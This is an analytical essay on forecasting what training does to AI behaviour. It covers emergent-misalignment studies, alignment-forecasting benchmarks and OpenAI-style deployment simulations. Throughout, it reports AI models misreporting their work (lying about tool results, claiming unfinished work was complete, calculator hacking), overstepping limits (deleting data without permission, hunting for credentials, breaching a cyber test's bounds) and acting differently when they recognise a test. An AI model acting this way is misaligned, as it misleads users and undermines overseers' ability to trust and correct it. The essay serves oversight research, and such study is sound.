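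Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of experiments from nine research projects. They asked a model to predict how much each of a set of proposed changes would help, then compared its ranking of the changes with the actual ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across five projects, the average correlation was 0.51 without records and 0.77 when the model could read the results of earlier experiments from the same project. On one of these projects, they tried 13 AI models, and every model did better with records than any model did without them.

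Records from other projects helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison. They can also lead to wrong predictions. Wang and colleagues describe a simple statistical method that looked up similar changes in other projects and predicted that a variant of Muon, a training algorithm, would improve a system's score, but the score got worse. The system already used Muon, so the change was not the same there as it had been in the other projects.

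In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on records of nearly 500,000 programs. It predicted new programs' scores to within 5% of the true value 78.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for copying the score of the most similar past program and 18.6% for the best larger model without this training. The new programs were written for the same 17 tasks as the old ones, so the result shows how much experience with a task helps, but not how well the model would predict scores on unfamiliar tasks.

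A forecaster can also learn during a project. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), two AI models repeatedly changed a system's training data, forecast the resulting score and then saw the actual one. On a retrieval task, where the system has to find relevant documents, their average errors were 0.64 and 1.55 points.

These results weaken the first premise in two ways. They suggest that experts without relevant records will forecast worse than developers who have them, though none of these studies tested developers on their own projects. They also show that a developer does not have to rely on her own judgement. If she acts on the forecast of an AI model that has read her laboratory's records, the relevant accuracy is the model's, which a survey of human experts does not measure.

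### Training loss

Developers forecast a model's loss particularly well. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the examples in its training data, and training reduces it. In pre-training, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve. It also falls in a regular way as developers use larger models and more data, a pattern called a scaling law. To use a scaling law, developers train a series of smaller models to completion, fit a curve to their final losses and extend the curve to the model they plan to train next. They can make this forecast before the large run begins, but it depends on the smaller runs having followed the same pattern.

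Zhao and colleagues studied a related method, forecasting the rest of a training run from its beginning. They collected 682 real runs and gave forecasters the first 20% of each, along with its settings, a description and some of the code. Their skill score is 0 for assuming that the last observed value will never change and 1 for a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, the best AI model scored 0.66, meaning its typical error was about a third of the error from assuming no change. A program given only the curve scored 0.62.

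Forecasts were worse for other kinds of runs. Progress is more erratic in reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for good outputs. The best AI model scored 0.43 on the resulting reward curves, and the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13. Scores were also lower on runs that members of the public had uploaded with few recorded measurements. No forecaster could reliably predict which runs would fail. Access to related runs again helped, cutting the error on loss curves by 39%.

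Experts can therefore forecast some results of training, but a good forecast of the loss may be of little use to an overseer who wants to know whether a model will report its own mistakes. The loss is an average over an enormous number of examples, so a change in how the model acts in one rare situation would barely affect it. Two models with almost the same loss could make opposite choices in that situation. Researchers have had to ask experts directly about behaviour to find out whether they can foresee such changes. They did this in surveys on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad example.

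## See how well anyone forecasts what training does to behaviour

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user who seemed to be a beginner asked for some simple code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

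They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. It sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, that it would invite leading Nazis to dinner, or that a bored user should try something dangerous. Such answers made up about 20% of its replies to eight selected questions and about 6% of its replies to a larger set the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost none in thousands of samples.

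Small changes to the examples removed most of the effect. A model fine-tuned on the same requests, but with secure code in the replies, showed almost no misalignment. The same was true when the replies contained flawed code but the user had asked for flaws, for instance for a computer security class. A forecaster who looked only at the code could not have told this harmless set of examples from the harmful one.

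Owain Evans, the paper's senior author, told AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, that no theory had led the team to look for the effect. They had been testing whether models can describe their own habits. The model that wrote insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned, which made Betley curious enough to try some open-ended questions. Evans was sceptical at first, because fine-tuning on a narrow task can break a model and make its answers random.

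### The survey before publication

Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in mid-2026, Evans called this "a little survey" and said the participants did not know the team had already found the effect. He also said he did not know of any theoretical argument that had predicted it.

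This is better evidence than most stories about surprising discoveries, because the participants gave their opinions before they knew the answer. But Evans did not say how many people took part or what ratings they gave. The ratings of the invented results matter as much as those of the real ones. If the participants found both equally surprising, they could not tell the real results from the invented ones, but if they found the invented results more surprising, they had some ability to forecast.

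A rating of surprise also differs from an accuracy score. Suppose a forecaster considers 20 strange outcomes, gives each a 5% chance, and one of them happens. That one will surprise her, even though her probabilities matched how often the outcomes occurred. If she had to answer yes or no, she would say "no" 20 times and be right 95% of the time, with a *J* of 0. Estimating her *J* properly would require her forecasts for many training runs, including some that changed the model's behaviour and some that did not.

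The survey suggests that, before 2025, a developer who had never heard of emergent misalignment would have expected no broad effect from training on any narrow set of examples. Her *J* for this behaviour in such an exercise would therefore have been close to 0, like that of the overseer who predicted "comply" for every system.

The participants also had an easier task than a developer, who has to think of the possible results herself rather than judge a list of them. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Evans for AXRP, said it would not have occurred to him to test for this result.

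### Surprises since the discovery

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans described three further cases of unexpected effects, which differ in what they show about forecasting.

In the first, his group fine-tuned a model on about 200 examples in which a user asked for the name of a bird and the model gave one that was used in the 19th century but had since fallen out of fashion. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It named the electric telegraph as a recent invention, and it sometimes expressed the period's views about men and women. Evans said the group found this by accident while trying to understand other odd results. The effect appears in some models and not others, and the group is still trying to work out why. So even the people who had discovered emergent misalignment did not foresee a closely related effect in their own experiments.

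In the second case, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that all fitted Adolf Hitler, such as his tastes in music. No single fact identified him, and none concerned politics. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting, because the researchers were testing whether harmless examples could produce a misaligned model, and they adjusted the set-up to make that happen. The case still shows how a forecaster can go wrong by checking training examples one at a time, since the facts were dangerous only in combination.

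The third case happened at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI companies train "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, including harmful ones, so that staff can measure what a model could do without safeguards. Some of Anthropic's helpful-only models turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, beyond a willingness to help malicious users. According to Evans, Anthropic did not intend this and did not realise it while staff were using the models internally. He thinks training a model to help with all kinds of bad activities probably gives it a somewhat bad disposition in general.

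That explanation sounds obvious now, but the published evidence had pointed the other way. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests, as a comparison for the insecure-code model, and it gave very few misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A developer who relied on that experiment would have expected helpful-only models not to show this kind of misalignment. The case also supports the argument's second premise less than it may seem to, because Anthropic had the finished models and could have tested them for malice at any time, though only by asking the right questions.

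People forecast other kinds of effects poorly too. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that researchers, including the one who ran the experiments, poorly predicted the results of six AI safety experiments.

However, Evans's cases don't show how often developers are wrong. People talk about these training runs because the results were strange. To judge the first premise as a claim about training in general, we would need to know how many ordinary runs turned out as expected, such as those where a model learned to write better summaries and nothing else changed.

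### How far surprise fades

Once people know about an effect, they may expect it in similar cases. Researchers soon found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical, legal and financial advice. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with a later version of their paper, Betley and colleagues summarised the pattern as an innocent user request paired with a harmful or sinister reply. Anyone who knows this pattern can reasonably guess the effect of training on another set of examples that fits it.

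The same file contains an example of surprise fading for a worse reason. One referee called the result "very surprising". Another first described it as "an unexpected generalisation effect", but argued in a second report that it "isn't surprising", because earlier research had found that models share a single internal mechanism for refusing requests. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal was a different matter, since their model still refused most harmful requests and misbehaved in reply to innocent ones. Whoever was right, the second referee explained why the result should have been expected only after seeing it. Betley and colleagues write in the Nature version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, that as far as they know, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

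Knowing the rule also leaves much of the outcome uncertain. In the peer review file, Betley and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI researchers who mixed bad examples with good ones. Bad medical advice caused misalignment when it made up 25% of the examples, but insecure code did so only at 75%. The effect also varies by model. GPT-4.1 became much more misaligned than GPT-4o after training on insecure code, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. Even training the same model twice on the same examples can produce different amounts of misalignment. As with the machine learning experiments in the previous section, the direction of an effect seems easier to forecast than its size.

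Researchers do not agree on a theory that might fill these gaps. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three competing explanations. Fine-tuning may strengthen a malicious character that the model learned to imitate in pre-training, the model may pick up the intention or context that the examples imply, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. Without an agreed theory, forecasters have to reason from similar cases, and they will do worst when there are none.

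In a 2025 talk, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans listed predicting such behaviour in advance as an open problem. A year later, he told 80,000 Hours that researchers were probably getting better at it, but that models were also becoming more capable, so they pick up more from their training data and find cleverer ways to cheat.

### Teaching a model to forecast its own training

One way to improve forecasts is to have the model predict the effects of its own training, which researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried. A simple version would be to show the model some of the training examples in its prompt, ask it a question on another subject, and treat its answer as a forecast of what it would say after fine-tuning. This does not work well for emergent misalignment, because reading examples of insecure code does not change a model's behaviour the way fine-tuning on them does.

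The researchers therefore trained the model to make the forecast. They wrote questions and slightly malicious answers on 100 advice topics, such as careers and personal finance. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each topic and recorded how it answered questions on the others. They then showed the original model a few examples from one topic and a question from another, and trained it to produce the answer given by the copy fine-tuned on the first topic. For instance, it might see bad career advice and have to forecast what a copy trained on that advice would tell someone who asked how much to invest.

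For this training, the researchers drew examples from 50 of the subjects and questions from 50, which made 2,500 pairs, and they kept other pairs for testing. An AI judge scored the malice of the forecast answers and the real answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the typical gap between the two scores.

With a model of 4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, including weights), the method's forecasts were closer to the truth than those of the untrained model. They also beat two stronger comparisons that used real answers from fine-tuned copies. One comparison mixed up which subject the copies had been trained on, and the other mixed up which subject the questions came from. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, the method did worse than both of these comparisons. One reason is that the subject the small model had been trained on made little difference, so there was little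 to forecast.

The researchers point out that bad advice on one subject leads fairly predictably to bad advice on another, and that a person who had seen a few examples might forecast it just as well. They wanted to test the harder problem of forecasting effects that people could not foresee, including several from Evans's group, but could not reproduce those effects in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The project therefore shows that a model can learn to forecast a familiar pattern in new subjects, but we don't know whether it could have forecast the bird-name result.

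### Forecasting from the training data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the accuracy figures that the survey lacks, although its forecasters were AI models. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 sets of examples and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, before and after. This gave them more than 5,000 questions of the form "will fine-tuning this model on these examples make this behaviour clearly more common?" The forecaster could read the examples but not see the trained model.

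The answer was yes in only about 22% of the test cases. To keep this base rate from inflating the scores, Chen and colleagues scored yes-or-no answers on a test set with equal numbers of yes and no cases, where accuracy equals (1 + *J*)/2.

| Forecaster | Accuracy when half the cases are yes | *J* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.8% | −0.02 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.0% | 0.02 |
| Chen and colleagues' own system | 69.7% | 0.39 |

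The first two are general-purpose models that were given some of the examples and produced a probability. Both were released long after emergent misalignment became famous, so their training data probably described it. That was evidently not enough for them to predict when the effect would occur. Models that forecast their own behaviour without special training did no better than chance either, though Chen and colleagues caution that these were weaker models, which may forecast badly in general.

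In Chen and colleagues' own system, one AI model searches the training examples for corrupting patterns and writes a report, and another rates how strongly those patterns push towards each kind of bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines the ratings with how often fine-tuning had caused that behaviour in the past and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning. The formula relies mostly on the highest rating given to any behaviour, which suggests that a set of examples tends to make a model worse in many ways or in none. They fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with unfamiliar examples, so it had to forecast from old systems to new ones, as a developer does.

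A *J* of 0.39 would pass the test if the small prize were worth a tenth of the large one, but fail if it were worth half. But this *J* measures how well the system forecasts whether a behaviour will become more common. The same forecast would usually have a lower *J* for predicting what a model will do on one occasion, because a model that has become more deceptive still tells the truth much of the time.

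Other limits make the figure hard to apply to a developer's real decisions. Chen and colleagues measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions and tested only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, which is a small part of how companies train models. They also told the forecaster which behaviour to look for, so it might correctly rate a list of old bird names as harmless on all 16 counts and still miss the most obvious change in the trained model.

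Some of the information forecasters need may also be in the model before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a test question, could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. A developer who has the original model can collect this evidence before the training run, but a survey participant cannot.

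### When part of the answer is already in

Forecasts improve further when someone has trained the model and measured its behaviour on the subject of the training. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models in many different ways on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine. They then compared how often each model gave unsafe advice on that subject with how often it did so on another, such as home repairs. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a single line:

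Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(*p*₁).

Here *p*₁ is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and *p*₂ is the rate on the other subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. α and β are the intercept and slope of the line for that pair of subjects. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.8, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe home repair advice about 31% of the time.

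Much the same line held for models of different sizes from different companies, so Mukherjee and colleagues could fit it to four of the models and use it to predict the fifth's results. For unsafe advice, the predictions typically accounted for about two thirds of the variation in those results (a median *R*² of 0.67). For excessive flattery, the figure was 0.94. Among the exceptions, one model's unsafe medical advice increased much more slowly than the other models' did after training on reckless sports advice.

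This is strikingly orderly for something that surprised almost everyone in early 2025. But a forecaster needs to know *p*₁ to make a prediction from the line, and finding *p*₁ means training the model and asking it some medical questions.

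## Compare predictions made by running the trained model

Once a model has been trained, an overseer who wants to know how it answers medical questions can ask it some. She doesn't have to infer its behaviour from the training data and method, so the argument's second premise needs separate evidence.

Someone who predicts a model's behavior by running it still has to choose the prompts. Developers often test a new model on difficult prompts that earlier models handled badly. These prompts expose weaknesses well, but they don't represent what people usually type, so a model's failure rate on them can be far from its failure rate in everyday use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a more representative test they developed at OpenAI. They used it to predict how often new models would misbehave in public use, then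 compared the predictions with what the models did.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
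4. An AI grader checks every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the predicted rate. The researchers then freeze the predictions and the grading instructions.
5. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of the new model's real replies.

Each simulation covers a single reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating longer exchanges in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the predictions.

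The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the predictions apply only to the remaining traffic. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour on the list, eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech or praise for extremists, and nine were misaligned behaviour, such as telling a user that a task was finished when it was not.

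All of these were rare. The most common one in GPT-5.4 was stating something as fact when the model's written reasoning indicated it was not true, which happened in about 0.3% of replies. The grader also makes mistakes. Because it checks both the simulated and the real replies, a consistent mistake will affect both rates, so the prediction can look accurate even if both rates are wrong.

### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

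Williams and colleagues first tested whether their simulation could predict if each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts from real conversations and covers only nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with a change of that size.

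The real rate rose in eight of the 13 cases and fell in five. The simulation predicted a rise in seven of the eight and none of the five, so its *J* for predicting a rise was about 0.88. The difficult prompts predicted a rise in five of the eight and two of the five, for a *J* of about 0.23.

Thirteen cases are too few for precise figures. The 95% confidence interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from about 64% to nearly 100%, and the one for the difficult prompts runs from about 25% to 81%. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts did not predict correctly concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the prompts on that topic, so the test could not show a change in either direction. When Williams and colleagues included the cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts were right in 16.

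### Predicting how common it will be

The simulation also predicts a rate for each kind of misbehaviour, which is harder to get right than the direction. Williams and colleagues compared 60 predicted rates with the real ones for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 combined. The correlation was 0.91 on a log scale, where a rise from 5 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

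The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it seems, because misbehaviour that was common in one model tends to be common in the next. Williams and colleagues published all 20 rates for GPT-5.4. The simulated rates correlate with the real ones at about 0.88 on a log scale, but GPT-5.2's real rates correlate with GPT-5.4's at about 0.87. Someone who had never run GPT-5.4 could have nearly matched the simulation on this measure by using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

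Williams and colleagues had planned for this comparison. They preregistered the hypothesis that their predictions would beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same, meaning that they published the hypothesis and the scoring rule before looking at the results. If the grader flagged *K* of *N* real replies and the predicted rate was *p*, the score was

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

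A lower score is better because it means the prediction assigned a higher probability to the observed number of flags. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test did not support the hypothesis (*p* = 0.66).

The table gives six of the 20 rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real |
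|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, such as inventing the result of a search. It correctly predicted that the rate of such lies would roughly triple. The error that worsened its preregistered score the most was on fabricated facts, where it predicted that the rate would halve, but the rate rose. This error was enough to make the simulation's average score worse than that of the no-change assumption.

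The simulation's largest proportional error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

They also point out that the simulation did better where rates changed more. Its prediction was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, since overseers most need to know about large changes. But grouping the behaviours this way favours the simulation, because the old rate is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group, and nobody knows before a release which group a behaviour will fall into.

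The accuracy of the no-change assumption also bears on the argument's first premise. A developer can make this assumption before training begins, so it is a forecast of training, and it was right to within a factor of 1.5 for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Stories about emergent misalignment leave out these uneventful results. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models from one company, so their similarity does not show that forecasts would be as accurate for an unusual training run.

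### When the researchers made the predictions

The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The figures for GPT-5.4 above come from the second set, so the researchers could not have adjusted those predictions to fit the results.

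The first set did worse against the difficult prompts. The researchers converted the prompt scores into predicted rates using the relationship between prompt scores and real rates in earlier models. The first set had no statistically significant advantage over either the prompts or the no-change assumption (*p* = 0.13 and 0.64, respectively). The second set beat the difficult prompts, but the researchers later found a mistake that had made the prompts look worse than they were. After they corrected it, the advantage was only just significant (*p* = 0.047). They do not treat this result as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

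### Where the errors come from

A simulation can go wrong in two ways even if the grader is perfect. People may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one, and the replay may differ from the conditions in which the real model runs. Williams and colleagues separated these by running a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own release. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

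predicted rate ÷ real rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ real rate).

Both rates in the first ratio come from simulations, so that ratio measures the effect of using old conversations. The second ratio compares a simulated rate with a real one on the same kind of conversation, so it measures the effect of the replay conditions.

Suppose the simulated rate is 10 in 100,000 on old conversations and 15 on new ones, and the real rate is 30. Using old conversations lowers the prediction by a factor of 1.5 and the replay conditions lower it by a factor of 2, so the prediction is a third of the real rate. If the simulated rate on old conversations had been 30, the two errors would have cancelled and the prediction would have matched the real rate. An accurate prediction therefore does not prove that the simulation was realistic.

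For GPT-5.4, the replay conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without the effect of those conditions, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software than ChatGPT uses to serve its users. They say they have since fixed this.

This fix did not remove the problem. OpenAI reported a similar check in its system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's safety. In that check, GPT-5.5 replied to its own users' conversations. The median difference between simulated and real rates was still a factor of 1.5, and several differences were too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI had also published predictions for GPT-5.5, but it could not fairly check them because it had since changed the simulation so much.

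Using old conversations caused smaller errors, but these may be harder to avoid. Rates of misbehaviour vary from week to week even when the model stays the same. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more within a single model's release than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those periods. They suggest using only the most recent conversations, but this would not help if a new feature led people to use the model in new ways.

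The researchers had the finished model and could run it as often as they liked, so neither kind of error comes from ignorance about training. Both arose because the researchers could not exactly reproduce the situations the model would meet. Someone who wants to predict a system by running an exact copy faces the same obstacle.

### New and rare behaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the public used the model. Auditing has an advantage over forecasting from the training data because an auditor who has thousands of a model's replies can notice something that nobody thought to look for. The survey participants who were surprised by emergent misalignment had only descriptions to go on.

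It is only one example, however, and calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Williams and colleagues had predicted that none would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The test of that prediction assumes the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one success is little evidence for that.

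Very rare behaviour may not appear in a simulation. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model does something disastrous once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including an example. The researchers could choose conversations more likely to cause trouble and then correct the estimated rate for that choice, but they would still miss behaviour that appears only in situations unlike any in the old conversations.

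### Agents that use tools

Models increasingly work as agents that edit files, run programs and send messages. Replaying this work is harder than replaying a chat, because each step depends on what the tools return. An overseer could give the new model access to live systems, but the model might then cause the damage she is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to agents. For realism, they gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed an AI judge a real and a simulated version of the same work and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5%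 of the time when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

OpenAI has since used this method on newer models. It simulated its own staff using GPT-5.6 Sol and found more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, such as deleting data without permission. When staff later used the model, OpenAI's monitoring showed an increase of similar size. This is the kind of check the second premise requires, since the prediction covered actions as well as words and was roughly right.

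OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation with 54,218 coding tasks. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same tasks. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Although serious misbehaviour fell overall, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. In this simulation, the judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, so it could sometimes tell the difference. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it knew it was being tested, which may have changed what it did.

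### Predictions by outsiders

Only the developer has recent private conversations, but other people can use public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulations with 100,000 of these conversations. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The simulations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given way 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but well below the accuracy with private conversations.

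Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. Given the old conversations, GPT-5.1 did calculator hacking about as often as it did in real use, although nobody had seen that behaviour when the conversations took place.

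For six kinds of misbehaviour closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was larger for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without knowing the model's reasoning.

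They also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an AI judge count the replies with any sign of misalignment. For 11 of these models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model acts when the stakes are high, or Petri's scores may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. Either way, another company, a regulator or a customer could roughly predict a model's behaviour without the developer's private data.

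### Predicting the remaining scores from a few

Running a model on a few tests can also make it easier to predict how it will do on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the possible combinations. They found that a simple formula could predict most of the missing scores fairly well. After rescaling the scores, it is

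score ≈ average + *model* + *benchmark* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.

*Model* and *benchmark* are adjustments for how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. *u*₁ and *u*₂ describe the model's particular strengths, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ describe how much the benchmark depends on each strength. An algorithm estimates all these numbers from the known scores.

To imitate the release of a new model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models and predicted each one's scores using only older models and a few of its own results. The median error was 9.2 points with one result, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten, on scales that mostly run from 0 to 100. These figures exaggerate the improvement, because the researchers counted every result they had revealed as a perfect prediction. If a model had 30 scores, revealing ten would set a third of the errors to zero and pull down the median.

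They also tested whether the formula could predict which of two models would do better on a benchmark when at least one of the scores was hidden. It was right for 83.8% of pairs, and for 92.1% of those whose true scores differed by at least five points. The language-processing experts did no better than chance at comparing research ideas, but they had no results for either idea, while the formula used about half of each model's other scores.

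The formula works because benchmark scores are strongly correlated. In the groups of models and benchmarks for which every score was known, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation, and the first was roughly general ability. But most benchmarks measure what a model can do, so these results are weak evidence about whether a capable model will report its own mistakes. The published scores also come from tests run under different conditions, and the formula predicts the score someone would publish, which may differ from the score in a controlled test.

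### What carries over from poor forecasts

These results show that the second premise does not follow from the first for behaviour that is common enough to appear in a test. A developer who has no idea why training made a model lie about its tools more often can still predict the new rate almost exactly by running the model.

Nobody has tested forecasting and running the model on the same cases, so it is hard to say how much better running the model is. The closest comparison is with Chen and colleagues' forecasts of bad behaviour after fine-tuning, the best of which had a *J* of 0.39. The deployment simulation had a *J* of 0.88, but on 13 cases chosen because the rate had changed substantially, which probably made them easier to predict.

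Some difficulties of forecasting remain after training. Someone still has to think of the behaviour or find it in an audit, and the model may later encounter situations that no test covered. Both problems are worst for rare acts in unfamiliar conditions, where a developer who can run the model may know little more than one who cannot. The second premise is most plausible in those cases and least plausible for an overseer who has watched a system do the same kind of work thousands of times, although she cannot tell from a good estimate of how often it misbehaves whether it will do so next time.

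## Check whether a predicted rate covers the single decision

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the challenge in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

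Someone who knew only this rate would do best to predict that the model will stay within the limits on the next run, and she would be right about 79% of the time. But she would make the same prediction before every run, so her *J* would be 0. To do better, she would need to know something about the particular run. Chance may make this impossible. It may also be difficult because the model acts differently when it recognises a test, or because the situation is unlike any that anyone has tried.

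### When chance settles the choice

Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of complying with an instruction, and a fresh random draw settles each case. A predictor who always says "comply" is right 90% of the time, but her *J* is 0, like that of the overseer who expected every system to comply. She cannot improve her predictions by studying the model more closely, because she already knows the exact probability and the draw has not happened yet.

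The same goes for the programmers in Soares and Fallenstein's example. Their 90% accuracy gave a *J* of 0.8, assuming they were equally accurate about both acts. If they are right 90% of the time only because the system cooperates in a random 90% of cases, their *J* is 0.

Running a copy of the system does not solve this problem if the copy makes its own draw. Let θ be the probability that a given system complies, and let *m* be the average of θ over all the systems the predictor deals with. If she runs one copy of each system and predicts that the original will do the same, then

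*J* = Var(θ) / [*m*(1 − *m*)].

The numerator is the variance of θ, which measures how much the systems' policies differ. The denominator is the variance of a single act by a randomly chosen system. *J* is therefore the share of the variation in the systems' acts that comes from differences between their policies. The table gives three examples.

| Systems | Accuracy of one copy | *J* |
|---|---|---|
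| Every system complies 90% of the time | 82% | 0 |
| Half comply 90% of the time, half 10% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Nine in ten always comply, the rest never do | 100% | 1 |

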